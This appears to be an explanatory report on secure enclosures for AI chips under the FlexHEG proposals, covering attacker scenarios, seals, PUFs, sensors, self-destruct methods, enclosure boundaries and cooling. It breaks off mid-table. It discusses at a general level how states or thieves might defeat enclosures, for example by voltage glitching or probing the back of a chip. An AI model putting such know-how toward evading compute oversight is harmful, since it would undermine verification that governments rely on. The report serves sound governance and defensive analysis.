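# Tamper resistance and secure enclosures in the FlexHEG proposals for AI chips

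## What FlexHEG proposes and which attackers it must withstand

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are proposed additions to AI chips that would let the chips' owner prove to a regulator or a rival state how it has used them. They could also stop the chips from running work that breaks an agreed rule. The owner keeps the chips in its own building, so if it wants to escape the rule, it can open a server, attach instruments to the circuit board and spend months trying to defeat the checking mechanism.

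FlexHEG is a proposal for accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that are specialised for training and running AI models. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres. FlexHEG would add two components to each accelerator or small group of accelerators. A guarantee processor, a small and auditable chip, would sit between the accelerator and everything it connects to, and would monitor the accelerator's use. A secure enclosure, a physical barrier with any sensors it needs, would surround both chips so that nobody can read or alter what happens inside.

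This arrangement mainly produces attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements by a device about its identity, configuration or past use. For example, a developer could show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the actual amount or anything else about the model. Other parties can trust the statement only if the signing key has never left the device. The guarantee processor could also restrict the accelerator directly, for instance by blocking it whenever the owner lacks a current licence.

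Enclosures come in two broad types. A tamper-evident enclosure retains signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure senses interference and immediately erases keys or disables the chip.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned three reports on the idea, all dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) gives the overview. Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", developed the original concept. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers treaties between states. The overview specifies that the enclosures must hold even against highly motivated states.

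### Why software and firmware are not enough

A new physical enclosure is expensive and slow to develop. The quickest option using existing protections is software that runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a record of the code and data loaded into it. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building records of AI training this way. The method can support claims about what someone did with a chip, but it cannot stop the owner from running other software outside the sealed environment.

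Firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own components, offers stronger control. Many chips have a feature called Secure Boot, which accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer could issue firmware that stops the accelerator unless a regulator periodically authorises its use. This method is also vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne note that disturbing a chip's voltage just as it checks the signature can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned code. Designers have defences against this, such as repeating the check, but they usually plan for an attacker who does not own the machine.

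Petrie and Aarne also observed in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing, a trusted execution environment for GPUs, resists sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), updated that August, still lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The protection it describes now extends to eight linked GPUs and covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device that eavesdrops on a memory connection. Nvidia's scheme also relies on a protected host processor from Intel or AMD. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker with physical access to a server's memory can defeat the protections on such hosts. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and a statement from Intel (2025) both place this kind of attack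 out of scope.

Petrie and Aarne think existing products may still be useful for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a serious effort to break them, and as a stopgap between states while better hardware is being developed. These products offer less assurance against an owner backed by a state's laboratories.

### Four scenarios

The technical report lists six ways to defeat a FlexHEG system. An attacker might exploit bugs in the firmware, disguise a forbidden workload as a permitted one, physically tamper with the device, plant flaws during design or manufacture, secretly connect computer clusters that it has declared separate, or steal the keys that authorise devices. A secure enclosure protects against physical tampering but does little against the other attacks. For example, a cable secretly connecting two clusters would run outside the enclosures.

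The amount of physical tampering to expect depends on who the attacker is and what they want to achieve. Petrie and Aarne consider four scenarios. The table combines these scenarios with Aarne and Petrie's estimates of how many devices an attacker needs for each aim.

| Scenario | Attacker | Covert or overt | Devices to compromise | Enclosure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI company, acting through a few trusted employees | Covert | A small, well-chosen subset | Tamper-evident |
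| Treaty verification | A state, with perhaps hundreds of specialists | Covert | Many to hide a large training run; a few to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning | Tamper-evident |
| Treaty enforcement | A state, with perhaps thousands of specialists once it defects openly | Covert or overt | Thousands or millions to escape licensing | Tamper-responsive, disabling the accelerator for good |
| Protection of model weights | Outside thieves or rogue employees | Either | One | Tamper-responsive, erasing data and keys |

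In the domestic case, the attacker is a company whose main worry is a whistleblower among its own staff, so it has to involve few people. It can tamper only with as many accelerators as it could plausibly report as lost if an inspector asked for them. It would probably prefer a firmware bug that it can later describe as an honest mistake. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests, as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind.

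States can keep much larger secrets, and their security services exist partly to do covert technical work. A state that helps design the enclosure might also leave a weakness in it to exploit later.

Weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, raise a different problem because a thief needs to copy them only once. Petrie and Aarne do not label this attacker covert or overt, but the label matters little, since discovering a broken seal afterward does not undo the theft. The enclosure therefore has to erase its secrets before the thief reaches them.

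*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) instead sorts attackers into tiers by their resources, arguing that "tamper-proof" is not a yes-or-no property. Attackers below the second tier mostly target weak firmware and licence checks. The second tier consists of well-resourced groups operating from permissive countries, for which physical attacks are realistic but still selective. The enclosure required also depends on whether the attacker minds being caught, which can change even when a state's resources stay the same.

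### Covert and overt adversaries

The technical report assumes that a state under treaty verification is a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, rather than an overt one, which no longer cares about being caught. It assumes this because verification is meant to tell the other parties whether the state is complying with the treaty. A state that openly breaks the treaty has already shown them that it isn't, so it gains nothing by forging attestations, and the other parties lose nothing if it destroys every guarantee processor it owns. Verification therefore only needs to defend against attacks that leave the other parties believing a false report. An enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering is enough for this, provided somebody inspects it.

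Enforcement must guarantee how accelerators will behave in the future, even if their owner later leaves the agreement. Suppose a treaty requires every accelerator to stop working unless several governments have approved its licence. A state complies for five years, accumulates a million accelerators, and then announces that it is leaving. It bars the inspectors and openly puts thousands of engineers to work on removing the guarantee processors. Signs of tampering no longer help, because everyone already knows the state is tampering. The treaty's restrictions hold only if breaking into an accelerator makes it unusable.

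An overt attacker can also practise more freely. A covert attacker may leave evidence if a break-in fails, but a state that has already defected can destroy thousands of accelerators until its engineers find a method that works. If that method succeeds half the time, the state keeps half its remaining fleet. Petrie and Aarne therefore count the success rate among the factors that determine whether such an attack can scale, along with equipment availability and the time and money each modification takes.

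Even a perfect enclosure would only temporarily constrain a state that can manufacture chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that such a state could leave an agreement gradually by producing accelerators without the FlexHEG additions. Enforcement thus applies to chips already in service and delays a defecting state by the time it needs to replace them.

### How secure is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne's standard is that circumventing the device should not be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that it made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections, even though it did not verify compliance perfectly. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for years after joining it in the 1970s.

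The standard is reasonable, but it protects much better against some attackers than others. Suppose that each device an attacker alters has a probability *q* of giving the scheme away, whether through an inspection, a whistleblower or a bungled attempt, and that these risks are independent. An attacker who alters *n* devices is then exposed with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1 per cent, the risk of exposure is about 63 per cent for a hundred devices, and exposure is almost certain for a thousand. The labour and equipment needed also grow with *n*. A state that wants to conceal a large training run must alter many accelerators, so it faces heavy costs and near-certain discovery even if each enclosure is mediocre. But a state that wants to fine-tune a model in a forbidden way may need only a few accelerators, so tamper evidence deters it much less than the table suggests.

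The calculation may overstate the strength of the defence, because the risks may not be independent. If a state finds a way in that leaves no trace, *q* falls to nearly zero for every device at once, and the state pays for the discovery only once. The remaining protection is the cost of repeating the attack on each further device. Petrie and Aarne think states can likely defeat the best existing enclosures, and they find the cost per additional device hard to estimate. For treaties, that cost is the most important number, and existing certificates do not provide it either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US government standard for cryptographic modules, did not explicitly consider states as attackers. The agenda also cites estimates from leading firms that developing hardware that resists states would take 18 months to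 4 years.

To steal model weights, however, an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a failure only ruins a chip, a hundred attempts give the thief a 63 per cent chance of getting the model. An outsider or a rogue employee will rarely get a hundred attempts, but a state might. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could place its model on FlexHEG devices that another state controls, so that the second state can use the model privately but cannot copy or modify it. The potential thief would then be the owner of the devices, which could use a national laboratory and would need only one success. This combination is harder to defend against than any of the four scenarios alone, and raising the cost of attacking each device does little to help.

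The other half of the comparison is what cheating would gain. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement holds if the others detect a defector soon enough that its chance of winning the race for dominance is at most 75 per cent, the parties put the chance that an uncoordinated race ends in catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and winning is worth no more than about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power. As a rough check, if defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing and the existing balance is worth 1, defection is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost exactly what the defector gives up. A government that valued victory at three times the status quo would defect on the same odds. The enclosure can reduce a defector's chance of winning by making cheating slower or easier to detect, but it can't change how much a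 government values winning.

### The original vision and its revision

Dalrymple set out his first version of the idea in an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. It requires that any technically viable way around the checks, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, leave the device permanently inoperable. Each device would apply an agreed set of rules by itself, without a registry of chips or human inspections, and the authorities would not have to know who owned a device or where it was. The memo does not rely on deterrence, because punishment may be no use if the violation has already led to a catastrophe. The same objection applies to the later cost-and-benefit standard, which depends largely on violators expecting to suffer for it.

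Davidad sets a similar physical requirement in *flexHEG*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. An owner, even one with covert help from a foreign government, can always crush a machine or slice it open, but the machine should then "fail bricked", with no usable computing power and no readable data. He is more confident about software than hardware. A programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, showed in the 2010s that engineers can write software free of exploitable bugs, and he concludes that in software the defender wins in the limit. He calls security against physical and electromagnetic attack "less clearly possible". He is optimistic about it because any volume has a bounded surface, so a designer should be able to list every way that information could cross it and block each one. But it is hard to know that the list is complete. Aarne and Petrie observe that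 physical defences are much less suited to formal verification, the mathematical proof of correctness that gives Davidad his confidence about software.

By April 2025, Dalrymple and co-authors had concluded in the overview that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Some of their reasons are unrelated to the enclosure. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many of an AI model's safety properties precisely enough for a device to check them unaided, so owners will have to share some information with an authority. States might also regard binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

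The original design works only if everyone believes that the enclosure, the checks and the update mechanism are all essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could justify this belief before the technology has been widely used, so they regard occasional physical inspections as a practical necessity for early versions. Inspectors would need a registry of chip owners and locations, which would remove much of the privacy that the original design promised.

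They kept the requirements that the system be transparent and updateable and that its basic functions work without reporting back to anyone. They also made enforcement optional. A FlexHEG device may only attest to its use, and a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for such a device. The development plan in the technical report therefore starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could deploy within one to three years. Petrie and Aarne leave defence against an openly defecting state to a possible separate project, if a promising approach emerges. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such a defence is feasible.

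## How an enclosure detects tampering and responds to it

Petrie and Aarne would first build a tamper-evident enclosure, which needs the least new technology. More ambitious designs derive a secret key from the enclosure wall, or surround the accelerator with sensors that can trigger its destruction within milliseconds.

### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras to monitor material they cannot watch in person. An inspector fixes a seal across the joint of a container and records the seal's individual features, such as a random pattern of scratches. On the next visit, a broken seal or a different pattern shows that someone has opened the container. Cameras run day and night between visits.

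Petrie and Aarne expect both methods to be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware, and most data centres already have cameras. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, which makes it quicker to develop. Mistakes also do less harm, because a seal that breaks by accident leads to an investigation but leaves the accelerator working.

Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seal designs that attackers can apparently defeat, but they think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. To open ten thousand enclosures undetected, a state would have to forge or repair ten thousand seals and hide the work from cameras. Several layers of different seals would make this even harder.

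The owner of the data centre, however, controls the building, the power and the network, so it may be able to interfere with the camera footage. Inspectors would therefore need cameras with their own seals and signing keys. They would also need to watch the repair area, where staff have a legitimate reason to handle the machines.

### A key derived from the enclosure

A seal is useful only if an inspector visits, but a physically unclonable function (PUF) can reveal damage remotely. A PUF derives a secret key from the unique physical properties of an object. Chips usually derive such keys from tiny manufacturing differences in their memory cells. For a secure enclosure, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the electrical properties of a conductive mesh embedded in the wall.

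When the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh, corrects for small changes caused by temperature or age, and computes the key. The guarantee processor uses this key to sign attestations or decrypt stored data. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements change and the circuit cannot compute the right key. The device then cannot produce a valid signature, so other parties learn that something is wrong the next time they request one.

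This method needs no battery. The device doesn't store the key while it is switched off, so an attacker can't find the key by scanning an unpowered device.

The protection is weaker while the device is running. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The device must also move the key along internal wires and hold it briefly in registers, the small storage cells inside a processor, where laboratory instruments might read it. One partial defence is a "strong" PUF, which has enough randomness to produce many keys, so the device rarely has to read the same secret twice. But stored data must be decrypted with the key that encrypted them, so the device would still have to recreate some keys repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne also suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires without first destroying the mesh.

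Losing the key stops the accelerator from computing only if the key protects something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware or the settings that tune it. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all their devices. A rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. An enclosure PUF is therefore better suited to verification, where a broken device can no longer make credible claims, than to enforcement against a state that only wants the computing power.

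### Active sensing

Active sensors take measurements continuously. For example, a circuit can monitor the electrical resistance of a mesh, or the capacitance (ability to store charge) of a conductor that winds back and forth around the enclosure. Damage to the conductor changes its capacitance. If a reading moves outside its permitted range, the circuit starts the tamper response. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of such systems closer to milliseconds.

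Radio sensing is another way to monitor the whole interior. A transmitter sends radio waves through the enclosure, and a receiver measures how the walls and components reflect them. An object that enters the enclosure changes those reflections. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* listed both radio sensing and an active mesh as candidates in 2024. Petrie and Aarne caution that researchers had tested the radio prototype they cite only with metal probes, so the results do not show how well it detects other materials.

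Some attacks leave the wall intact and use light, radiation, extreme temperatures or disturbances in the power supply. Designers can add sensors for each of these, including one for how quickly the temperature changes. They can also spread out the sensors and let each one trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling a single component.

The sensors have to work even when the owner cuts the power, so they need a battery. The 2024 memo also proposes powering devices during shipment, as is done with refrigerated containers. It also suggests a fail-safe circuit that uses power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, so that the mechanism goes off if all power is lost. This would defeat an attacker who waited for the battery to run down, but it would also destroy an accelerator left in a warehouse for too long.

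Even sensors on the chip itself can respond too slowly. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes academic research on its Artix 7-series, an older family of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. The researchers found that the chip's voltage monitor was too slow to clear the memory before their attack took effect. An enclosure has to detect tampering, decide to respond and finish erasing before the attack succeeds.

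### Erasing keys and disabling accelerators

The right response depends on what the attacker wants. To stop a thief from taking model weights, the enclosure erases its data and keys. Commercial chips can already do this in a limited way. AMD's *Physical Security* describes an add-on for one of its chip families that monitors a debugging port and can erase a key from battery-backed memory.

The operator also needs to know about the tampering, so that nobody puts a compromised accelerator back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that misses one. This is more reliable than sending an alarm, because an attacker can block an alarm but would struggle to forge a signed "all OK" after the enclosure has erased the signing key. Network faults will also interrupt the signals, so investigators would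 have to deal with many innocent cases.

The enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently to be effective against a state that has openly left a treaty. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods for doing this.

| Method | What happens after detection | Can existing accelerators use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | Stored charge sends a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip | Yes, because the main chip needs no redesign |
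| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently closes thousands or millions of tiny connections, leaving the chip unable to work | No, because the manufacturer must build them into the chip |
| Nanothermite | An electrical pulse ignites a reactive material on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys critical components | Uncertain, because someone would have to add the material to the surface of a finished chip |

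Petrie and Aarne call antifuses highly effective, and spreading them throughout the chip would make the damage very hard to repair. But they estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and accelerators already in service would remain unprotected. Capacitors are the most practical choice for a retrofit, provided that the surge reaches the accelerator chip itself. If it burned out only a replaceable part on the circuit board, a state could repair the damage. Because the capacitors charge during normal operation, the design would need another energy source to protect an accelerator that has been off for months. Nanothermite is the most experimental of the three.

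### Who can set off the response

Petrie and colleagues specify that the detection and response mechanisms should be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. The guarantee processor has to receive messages and firmware updates, perhaps every three months. If it could also trigger self-destruction, anyone who stole the update keys or found a serious bug might be able to destroy a country's entire stock of accelerators at once, and few governments would install a device with that risk. With the two separated, a hostile update could still block the accelerators but could not physically destroy them.

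The owner of a FlexHEG device must not be able to switch off its tamper response. Ordinary commercial chips are designed on the assumption that the owner wants the protection. Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*, for example, describes chips that send a tamper alarm to the customer's own circuit design, which may or may not act on it. With a FlexHEG device, the customer may be the attacker, so the connection between sensor and response has to be fixed before the device leaves the factory.

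The separation makes false alarms harder to correct. Design & Reuse warns that poorly set sensor thresholds can cause needless shutdowns or let a real attack go unnoticed. A manufacturer would normally fix a bad threshold with an update. If no remote command can reach the tamper circuit, the manufacturer may have to visit or replace the devices.

Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare but do not set a rate. They suggest, as a rough guide, that an increase of about 1 to 2 per cent in data-centre costs would typically begin to count as a significant burden. If, on that basis, false alarms may destroy at most 1 per cent of accelerators over a five-year life, each accelerator can have at most about a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm per year. If it has twenty sensors and any of them can trigger the response alone, each sensor can produce only about one false alarm in 10,000 years.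 An owner of 100,000 accelerators would still lose about 200 a year.

Requiring two sensors to agree would greatly reduce random errors, but an attack that only one sensor detected would then succeed. It would also help less against faults that affect many sensors at once. For example, a cooling failure could raise the temperature across a whole data hall within minutes. If that triggered the tamper response, a single fault could destroy thousands of accelerators.

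A graduated response would limit the damage. After an ambiguous reading, the enclosure could erase the keys and take the accelerator out of service until an inspector had examined it. It would destroy the accelerator only on clear evidence of a breach. But an openly defecting state would not wait for the inspector, so an enclosure built to stop such a state has to destroy the accelerator on less evidence.

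### The record of certified devices

Tamper-responsive enclosures have existed for decades, mostly around cryptographic coprocessors, small cards that store keys for banks and governments. To meet level 4, the highest in FIPS 140, a device must have a complete protective envelope and erase its unprotected keys when it detects a breach. The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach this level. Tech Monitor reported at the time that, according to IBM, the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

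In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. They found no public record of anyone breaking these devices, although an older IBM coprocessor had been broken. In the best-known attack on an older model, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 in 2001 by exploiting a weakness in its software, without having to penetrate the enclosure. The attack is therefore poor evidence that the physical barrier was weak, but it shows that a strong barrier does not help if an attacker can make the processor inside release its secrets.

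The lack of a publicly known break is also limited evidence that these devices are secure, since a state that learned to open one would have good reason to keep that secret. Petrie and Aarne found little published information about how the enclosures work, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy. FlexHEG cannot rely on secrecy because rival states will trust the design only if they can inspect it, and inspection gives potential attackers the plans too. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours of more advanced US government work, which would be difficult to use in an open design for the same reason.

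The status of the certificates has changed since the 2025 count. *Certificate #4558* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, rates the IBM 4770 at level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and expires on 21 September 2026. On the same date, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a historical list, which federal agencies should not use for new purchases. The older IBM 4767 was already on that list, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*. Any of the four devices with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate is therefore no longer currently certified, although its enclosure is no weaker.

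The 4770's certificate also marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. FIPS 140-2 used this category for attacks for which it had no standard tests, such as inferring a key from a device's power consumption. The 4770 may well have defences against these attacks, but its level 4 rating is not evidence that it does. FIPS 140-3 adds tests for such non-invasive attacks at its higher levels.

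### AMD's protective sensor layer

In November 2026 AMD announced a different approach, which protects the chip directly instead of enclosing it. AMD describes its Versal tamper-resistant devices as the industry's first to have built-in protection against physical attacks on the back of the silicon. In the full announcement, which appears in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD claims more narrowly that they are the first FPGA-based or "adaptive" chips with this protection.

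Manufacturers usually mount chips face down, which leaves the back of the silicon as the side that laboratory instruments can reach most easily. Two months before the announcement, AMD acknowledged an attack of this kind on its older 7-series chips in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026). AMD said that the threat model for those chips did not cover physical possession, and advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

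In its new Versal chips, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors across the entire back of the main chip. The sensors detect physical attacks, and the chip will not start if anyone has tampered with the protective layer or removed it. AMD has also improved the circuits that detect voltage disturbances, including simultaneous ones on two supply lines. It expects to provide the first samples in the second half of 2027 and to begin production in the first half of 2028. The intended customers include defence, financial technology and data-centre networking companies, many of which now assemble their own combinations of enclosures and special-purpose chips (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*).

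This is good evidence that a major manufacturer considers chip-level tamper sensing commercially practical, but weaker evidence that the method would work for large AI accelerators. AMD rates the largest standard chip in the series at 184 trillion 8-bit operations per second for ordinary dense calculations. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's 2022 H100 accelerator at 1,980 trillion, nearly eleven times as many. Larger accelerators also produce far more heat, and much of it leaves through the back of the chip, where AMD places its sensors.

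The announcement includes no independent test results. Refusing to start is also a milder response than permanent destruction, because a state that bypassed the start-up check would still have a working chip. The Versal devices could be more useful as guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for this role because outsiders can audit their configuration and their regular structure may make hidden alterations easier to find. A protected FPGA would guard its own keys and logic, but FlexHEG would still need an enclosure around the accelerator and its connection to the FPGA.

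### Can an enclosure be tamper-proof?

Petrie and colleagues repeatedly call the FlexHEG enclosure "tamper-proof" in their overview. In the technical report, published the same month, Petrie and Aarne say that the best existing enclosures are very difficult to circumvent, but that a state could probably do it. Both also co-wrote the overview, so the reports probably differ because the overview describes what the enclosure should achieve, while the technical report assesses what is available. The overview does say that early versions may have to compromise on security, but "tamper-proof" is still misleading because nobody has yet shown how to build such an enclosure.

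The conclusion about states is an expert judgement based on public literature, and Petrie and Aarne do not cite a demonstration against a current level 4 device. The effort needed to break each additional device is also unknown, and it matters just as much. Suppose a state with a million accelerators openly leaves a treaty and assigns two thousand specialists to unlocking them. If each accelerator takes one specialist a 40-hour week, the work takes almost ten years. If each takes an hour, it takes about three months.

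Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years of its successor's launch. If the state had a method that worked every time but took a week per device, most of the accelerators would be obsolete before it could use them. If the method took an hour, the state would recover almost the entire fleet while it was still valuable.

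## Enclosing a chip, a server or a rack

The secure enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop, but each break-in exposes more accelerators. Two thousand specialists who each open one enclosure a week would need almost ten years to unlock a million separately enclosed accelerators, but only about seven weeks if each enclosure holds a rack of 72.

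Larger enclosures also make secret cheating easier. To hide a training run on 10,000 accelerators, a state would have to open either 10,000 single-chip enclosures or 139 racks. If each opening carries an independent 1 per cent risk of exposure, discovery is practically certain with single-chip enclosures but only about 75 per cent likely with racks.

### Choosing the boundary

A barrier around the chip has the smallest surface to defend, and the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. Petrie and Aarne think altering the logic beneath it would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. But engineers have to fit the barrier to each chip design.

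A small enclosure also leaves more wiring exposed, so the device has to encrypt more of its traffic. An Nvidia H100 accelerator exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory. It can exchange 900 with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's fast internal connection, and 128 over PCIe, the slower connection that leads to the wider network. If encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, as Petrie and Aarne assume, it would use about 11 per cent of the H100's computing power for memory traffic, about 3 per cent for NVLink and about 0.5 per cent for PCIe. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead.

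An H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a barrier around the package avoids the need to encrypt traffic between them, which would be the largest overhead. NVLink, which connects accelerators to each other, is harder to enclose. Nvidia's NVL72 rack uses it to connect 72 accelerators from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, but each tray holds only four of them. If each tray had its own enclosure, NVLink traffic between trays would have to be encrypted, while an enclosure around the whole rack would keep that traffic inside. Some network switches also perform calculations on the data passing through them. If the data are encrypted, those switches need the keys, so they also need their own guarantee processors and enclosures.

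| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Traffic to encrypt | Retrofit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | NVLink and network | Hardest, because it must fit each chip | Replace the package or its board |
| Circuit board | 1 or 2 | NVLink and network | Hard, because board layouts differ | Replace the board |
| Server tray | 4 in an NVL72, 8 in a typical H100 server | Network, plus NVLink in an NVL72 | Easier, because trays have standard sizes | Open or replace the tray |
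| Rack | 72 in an NVL72 | Network | Easier still | Open the rack or rely on spares |
| Data centre | Potentially all of them | Connections to the outside | Easiest, because walls and cameras exist | Staff work inside under observation |

Attackers can also take a board apart without touching the silicon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those assembly lines faced no tamper protection, but they show that people can rework boards on an industrial scale. One defence is to pair the components, so that each checks the others' identities and will not work with a substitute.

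At the other extreme, Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, published by FAR.AI, proposes securing an entire data centre. Third parties would use tamper-evident cameras to verify who had entered, and would combine this with attestations that existing chips can produce. This approach needs the least new hardware, but it puts the owner's staff inside the secured boundary, next to every accelerator.

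Other researchers would leave the accelerators unenclosed and monitor their communications. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed ways to verify compliance, but develops a way to record a cluster's traffic as evidence of what the cluster computed. This method does not address undeclared computers elsewhere. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that devices that intercept network traffic work only if they catch all or almost all of it. The building's owner has many ways to get data past these devices, such as running another cable or sending a signal through the power supply.

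Several boundaries can protect the same accelerator at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a larger enclosure around a chip-level barrier, which would make it harder to bring a focused ion beam or similar tool to the chip. The seven-week estimate would then cover only the outer enclosure, and the specialists would still have to defeat 72 inner barriers in each rack.

### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. Its 2025 successor, Blackwell Ultra, draws up to 1,400 watts, so the accelerators in a rack of 72 can release about 100 kilowatts. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the hardware-security literature deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, which produce far less heat, and conclude that adapting enclosures to AI chips "may require substantial work".

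The barrier can go between the chip and its cooling plate or around both. If it goes between them, all the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is *Pd*/(*kA*), where *P* is the heat flowing through it, *d* its thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. A B200 has roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. To carry 1,200 watts over that area, a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would need a temperature difference of about 375°C, and the chip would fail long before reaching it.

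A sensing mesh on plastic film, a common design for cryptographic modules, is therefore unsuitable for this position. Silicon conducts heat several hundred times better than plastic, and a silicon layer of the same thickness would add only about half a degree. The bonded silicon layer in AMD's new Versal chips is thus a more promising model, although the joint between the two pieces would add some thermal resistance.

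A barrier around the cooling plate avoids this problem but needs openings for the coolant, and air needs much larger openings than water. If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 1,200 watts of heat takes about 100 litres of air a second, or about 0.03 litres of water. Someone might insert a probe through the large openings of an air-cooled enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape.

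The radio system has to cover the whole interior, which is difficult in a computer full of metal parts. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) says that detecting tampering requires broad signal coverage, and calls achieving it one of the main challenges.

Liquid cooling requires much smaller openings. The pipes could pass through the wall behind a porous layer similar to the foam, or the coolant could stay inside permanently. In the second design, liquid circulates in a closed loop between the chip and a heat exchanger at the wall, where it passes its heat to a separate stream outside. This leaves no pipe for an attacker to reach through. However, the loop needs a pump, and if the pump fails, someone has to open the sealed enclosure.

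Petrie and Aarne want enclosures to work with both air and liquid cooling, because most existing data centres use fans while the NVL72 requires liquid. Liquid-cooled trays are also thinner, which lets designers pack accelerators closer together and use shorter cables. An enclosure that filled the saved space would slow communication and raise cabling costs.

### Repairs

Ideally nobody would open an enclosure after the factory had sealed it. Whether this is practical depends on how often the hardware inside fails. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Some of the 466 were planned, so hardware caused at most 78 per cent of the total, or about 363. The run used about 2,370 chip-years, which gives a failure rate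 *r* of at most about 0.15 per chip per year.

If failures are independent and the rate is constant, the probability that an enclosure with *N* accelerators goes a year without a failure is exp(−*rN*). Many interruptions need no physical repair because restarting the machine clears the fault, and others come from cables or switches outside the enclosure. In the last column, therefore, only one interruption in ten is assumed to require opening the enclosure.

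| Accelerators enclosed | No failure in a year, *r* = 0.15 | No opening needed in a year, *r* = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
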